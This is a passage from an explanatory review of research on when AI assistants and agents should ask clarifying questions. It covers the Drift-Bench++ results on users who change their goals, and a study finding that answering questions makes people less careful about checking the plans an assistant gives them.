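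These comparisons are weaker than the size of the study suggests. People chose their own repairs, and those who reworded may have faced harder problems. An outcome counted as "good" if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, so a user who asks a clarifying question has already nearly met the definition. Shao and colleagues also adjusted their labelling instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on ten sample conversations for each label, up from 56 percent agreement at the start. Because they tuned the instructions on those samples, the perfect match doesn't show how accurate the labels were on a quarter of a million other conversations.

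### Asking about the gap and using the answer

An assistant can notice that a request is unclear and still ask a question that doesn't help. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. One assistant asks for more context. The user repeats that they mean the operating loss carryforward, and the assistant gives a wrong figure. Another assistant asks which year the user means, the user says 2019, and the assistant answers correctly.

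When agents that operate a web browser ask questions, they usually don't ask about what the user left out. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 44 simulated users put 74 tasks into their own words, often leaving something out or adding a condition. Across nine recent models, only 24 percent of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. The agents met 69 percent of the requirements with the original instructions and 44 percent with the users' versions.

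Asking more questions might not have closed that gap. GPT-6 Astra didn't recover the loss even when it was required to ask a question. In 60 percent of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user said but still got a requirement wrong. In another 11 percent, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, for instance to confirm a price before sending an offer, and the unfinished task was scored as a failure.

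People can also misread the question. In a study reported in *Why and When* (2023), a person playing a search assistant asked someone, "what is the trip for?" and got the answer "winter break". The person playing the assistant had wanted to know whether this was a holiday or a business trip, and had to ask again. A program that stores whatever reply it gets might not notice that the answer didn't fit the question.

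A good answer helps only if the assistant uses it correctly. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small language models on conversations about financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they asked for clarification on 68 and 71 percent of ambiguous questions, but when they asked, their final answers were right only 28 and 18 percent of the time.

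Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty now is using the user's reply. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the simulated user gave a useful reply only if the model's question matched the expected one. Some of the model's wrong answers must therefore come from wrong questions, as the paper acknowledges. A correct reply can also arrive too late to help, as it did in many of the tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*.

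### Drift-Bench++

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) combines most of these difficulties in a test called Drift-Bench++. The researchers took tasks from existing tests of shopping and customer-service agents and broke each goal into separate requirements. A language model then wrote a faulty request for each goal, for example by omitting a requirement, getting a fact wrong or using an ambiguous word. In one task, the user wants a particular kind of black jeans for under $20 but mentions only "options that fit my budget". Fourteen products match the goal and 25 match the request. The researchers kept a request only if two language models agreed on its fault and the fault affected the correct result as intended.

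The simulated user normally starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses up 2 and each wrong proposal uses up 4. When too few points remain for another question, the agent has to submit its best guess.

The user may also change the goal without saying so, by adding, dropping or replacing a requirement or by switching to another task. Sometimes the agent's own question prompts the change. For example, when asked about the colour, the user might answer "black" and then wonder whether grey would be better. If they change their mind, their answer is out of date even though it was true when they gave it.

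The table shows success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. In web shopping, the figures are average scores that include partial credit.

| Method | Web shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Plain asking | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best method | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

Plain asking helped a great deal in retail service and very little in shopping. The best agents, which the researchers built for comparison, keep a record of what the user wants, cross out anything that no longer holds, and check a proposal against the record before submitting it. The one that did best in shopping and airline service, called self-evolving, also carries lessons about useful questions from one task to the next. Another method, more elaborate than plain asking, tracked its uncertainty about each part of the goal but scored 45.6 percent in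 shopping, well below never asking.

Asking questions helps more when requests have more faults. When each request had four faults instead of one, the airline agent that never asked succeeded 7 percent of the time, while the one that simply asked succeeded 47 percent of the time.

The user's behaviour affected success more than the decision to ask did. In retail service, plain asking succeeded 77 percent of the time with a patient user who volunteered details, and 41 percent of the time with a less patient one who refused half the questions they could have answered. That 36-point difference is twice what asking added in the main test. Both users are invented types, though, and the results don't show how many real people resemble either.

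**Learned or guessed.** Zhang and colleagues split success into two parts:

earned = average of success × [the agent learned every hidden requirement]

inferred = average of success × [the agent missed at least one]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The two parts add up to the success rate on tasks where the user's final goal contained something the agent hadn't been told.

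| Task and method | Earned | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, plain asking | 19.2 | 31.4 |
| Shopping, self-evolving agent | 28.9 | 26.0 |
| Retail, never asks | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Retail, plain asking | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Retail, self-evolving agent | 36.5 | 30.9 |

An agent that never asks can still succeed, because it finds some requirements in the shop's records and the user reveals others when rejecting a proposal.

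In shopping, the self-evolving agent's earned success was almost 10 points higher than plain asking's, but its inferred success was about 5 points lower. Some of its extra questions apparently confirmed what it would have guessed correctly anyway. In retail, plain asking mostly increased inferred success, which doubled, while earned success rose by less than 4 points. The questions may still have contributed to those inferred successes, because the category includes cases where an agent learned four of five hidden requirements and happened to get the fifth right.

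### Goals that change during the conversation

The researchers also ran the test without the changes of goal. Comparing the two versions explains much of the odd result in retail.

| Task and method | Goal stays the same | Goal may change |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, never asks | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| Shopping, plain asking | 62.5% | 54.8% |
| Shopping, self-evolving agent | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Retail, never asks | 73.4% | 49.9% |
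| Retail, plain asking | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| Retail, self-evolving agent | 86.4% | 71.4% |

When the goal stayed the same, plain asking raised retail success by 13 points, and nearly all of the gain was earned, so the questions did uncover what the user wanted. Letting the goal change then lowered success by 19 points, more than asking had added. The agent often identified the original goal but kept working towards it after the user had dropped it. Among plain-asking retail runs that failed after the right result had changed, 72 percent ended with something that would have satisfied the old goal, compared with only 8 percent in shopping.

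The self-evolving agent had no real advantage over plain asking when the goal stayed the same. It did better only when goals could change, which suggests that keeping the record up to date helped more than asking cleverer questions. In shopping with a fixed goal, asking differed from not asking by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

Real people do change their goals while an agent is working. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent, and their idea of a correct result often shifted as it worked. Some changed the plan after the agent had given its final answer. These people told the agent about their changes, whereas the simulated users in Drift-Bench++ mention theirs only if the agent asks. The simulation is probably too pessimistic about people who are paying attention, and more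 realistic about people who have gone to do something else. It also assumes that users always have a definite goal, which people with the unformed preferences discussed earlier would not have.

**A deployed agent.** To check whether such problems occur in practice, Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent over ten weeks, all with at least two user messages. Two language models judged whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions where the judges fully agreed, 23.7 percent contained such a message. Those sessions involved more tool calls and received lower ratings than comparable sessions without one.

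The figure leaves out sessions with a single message and those where the judges disagreed, so it is not a rate for all the agent's sessions. It includes people who changed their minds as well as people the agent misunderstood. It also misses anyone who gave up without saying so or never noticed that the result was wrong.

### What answering questions does to people

In *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference the person was free to choose. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, while the other half answered none.

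Everyone then received one sound plan and two plans that each had one planted fault. In one decision, a new door lock had to be in place within a week, but people could install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty plan might respect a person's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that took two weeks to arrive. People could accept each plan or say what they wanted changed.

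| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty part left unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Fault named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Fault noticed, as people recalled afterwards | 50% | 40% | No |
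| Plans for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Felt that the assistant understood them, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. The differences marked "no" are all in the direction of less careful checking, but each could be due to chance.

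People who answered questions were less likely to catch a fault in the parts of a plan that the questions had touched than a fault elsewhere. They accepted 60 percent of the plans with a fault in those parts, compared with 43 percent of the plans with a fault elsewhere, and they named the fault 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent. Both differences were significant. On faults elsewhere, they did about as well as people who had answered no questions, so they seem to have been less careful mainly where the assistant had asked. For example, a cook who has just told the helper to use plain yogurt may see plain yogurt in the parfait and not notice the nuts on top.

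The questions made people readier to accept both sound and faulty plans. Acceptance of sound plans rose by 15 points and acceptance of faulty plans by 13, so people didn't get much worse at telling them apart. They also had a good reason to accept more plans, because without questions the assistant filled in each preference at random, and those participants asked for a different option almost twice as often. The design can't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting a plan that fits the answer. People might also have read faster only because they had already thought about the options.

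The plans people accepted in the experiment had no consequences for them, and they might check more carefully before spending their own money. More importantly, two-thirds of the plans were faulty whether or not the assistant had asked questions. In ordinary use, questions are meant to reduce the number of faulty plans, so the experiment can't show whether answering them leaves people with more or fewer mistakes.

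### Whether the questions are worth it

If people accept 39 percent of faulty plans without questions and 52 percent with them, questions have to prevent more than roughly a quarter of the faults to reduce the number of faulty plans people accept. For example, if 40 of 100 plans are faulty without questions, people would accept about 16 of those 40. If questions reduced the number of faulty plans to 30, people would still accept about 16.

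In Drift-Bench++, plain asking reduced failures by 35 percent in retail service, 16 percent in airline service and 5 percent in shopping. By this standard, only the retail agent's questions clearly prevent enough failures to make up for the loss of care. The comparison is crude because it combines results from real people judging everyday plans with results from simulated people served by agents. It also ignores the work that questions save when the plan is sound. But it suggests that a question may do some harm if it hardly improves the result, even if the person enjoys answering it.

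Questions are most justified when the assistant would probably fail without them, as with the freelance programming jobs in the previous section, or when it chooses them based on how the answers would affect the result. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* chose its questions this way and often gave better answers while asking fewer of them. False assurance is a stronger objection to routine questions about small preferences, because they make a plan feel personal without making its other parts more likely to be right.

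### Ways to keep people checking

The helper can restate its whole understanding rather than only the answer it has just received: "A parfait with plain yogurt, nuts on top, in a glass." The cook then hears about the nuts, which the question about yogurt didn't cover. But the restatement can only include assumptions the helper knows it is making. If the helper has never considered that the parfait might have to travel on a bus, it won't mention that.

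Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something similar. After watching people miss errors in the long logs that agents produce, they compared three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with the summary that set out the task's requirements, and they liked it best. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A clear list of requirements can apparently create false assurance. People in the study looked for errors in an agent's answers, so it did not test whether restating the requirements before work begins would prevent some of those errors.

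A preview shows the person the result while they can still change it. Unlike a restatement, it can reveal assumptions that the assistant hadn't identified. For example, the cook can see that a wide glass won't fit in a bag. But the plans in *Is That Clear?* were previews, since nobody had bought anything yet, and people accepted 39 percent of the faulty ones even without a question to make them less careful. Some faults are also much easier to see than others. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a plan that broke a stated requirement, and only one identified a plan that contradicted its source.

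Checking an agent's work can take some skill. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people reviewing work with hidden defects, such as a billing program that handled refunds wrongly. Testing an approved charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should be zero. In 40 of 71 attempts, people examined something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 26 they fixed the defect. Some people saw evidence of the problem but didn't resolve it.

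Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has understood. Suppose 70 percent of plans are sound and people accept plans at the rates Zheng and colleagues found. When someone who answered questions accepts a plan, the probability that it is sound rises only to 77 percent, compared with 78 percent for someone who answered none.

The assistant could do more of the checking itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra checks on the parts of a plan that the assistant's questions covered, since people are least likely to find faults there. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out two rounds of review. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for ambiguous choices that matter and, before starting work that depends on them, asks about any it can't settle. Before reporting back, it reviews what it had to change along the way, then corrects the work, asks another question or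 qualifies its conclusions.

In Drift-Bench++, adding a final check to an agent that already kept a record of the user's requirements raised retail success from 69.2 to 71.6 percent, but made almost no difference in shopping or airline service. The check compares the proposal with the record, so it can't catch a requirement that the agent recorded wrongly or that the user has since dropped.

Zheng and colleagues also propose asking a question after the plan is ready, so that people compare it with their requirements, but they haven't tested this. A general question like "Does this look good?" would probably just get another yes. A specific one, like "The lock takes two weeks to arrive. Is that soon enough?", draws attention to the fault, but the assistant has to know which detail is doubtful to ask it. If the assistant also remembers the one-week deadline, it should find a different lock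 rather than ask.
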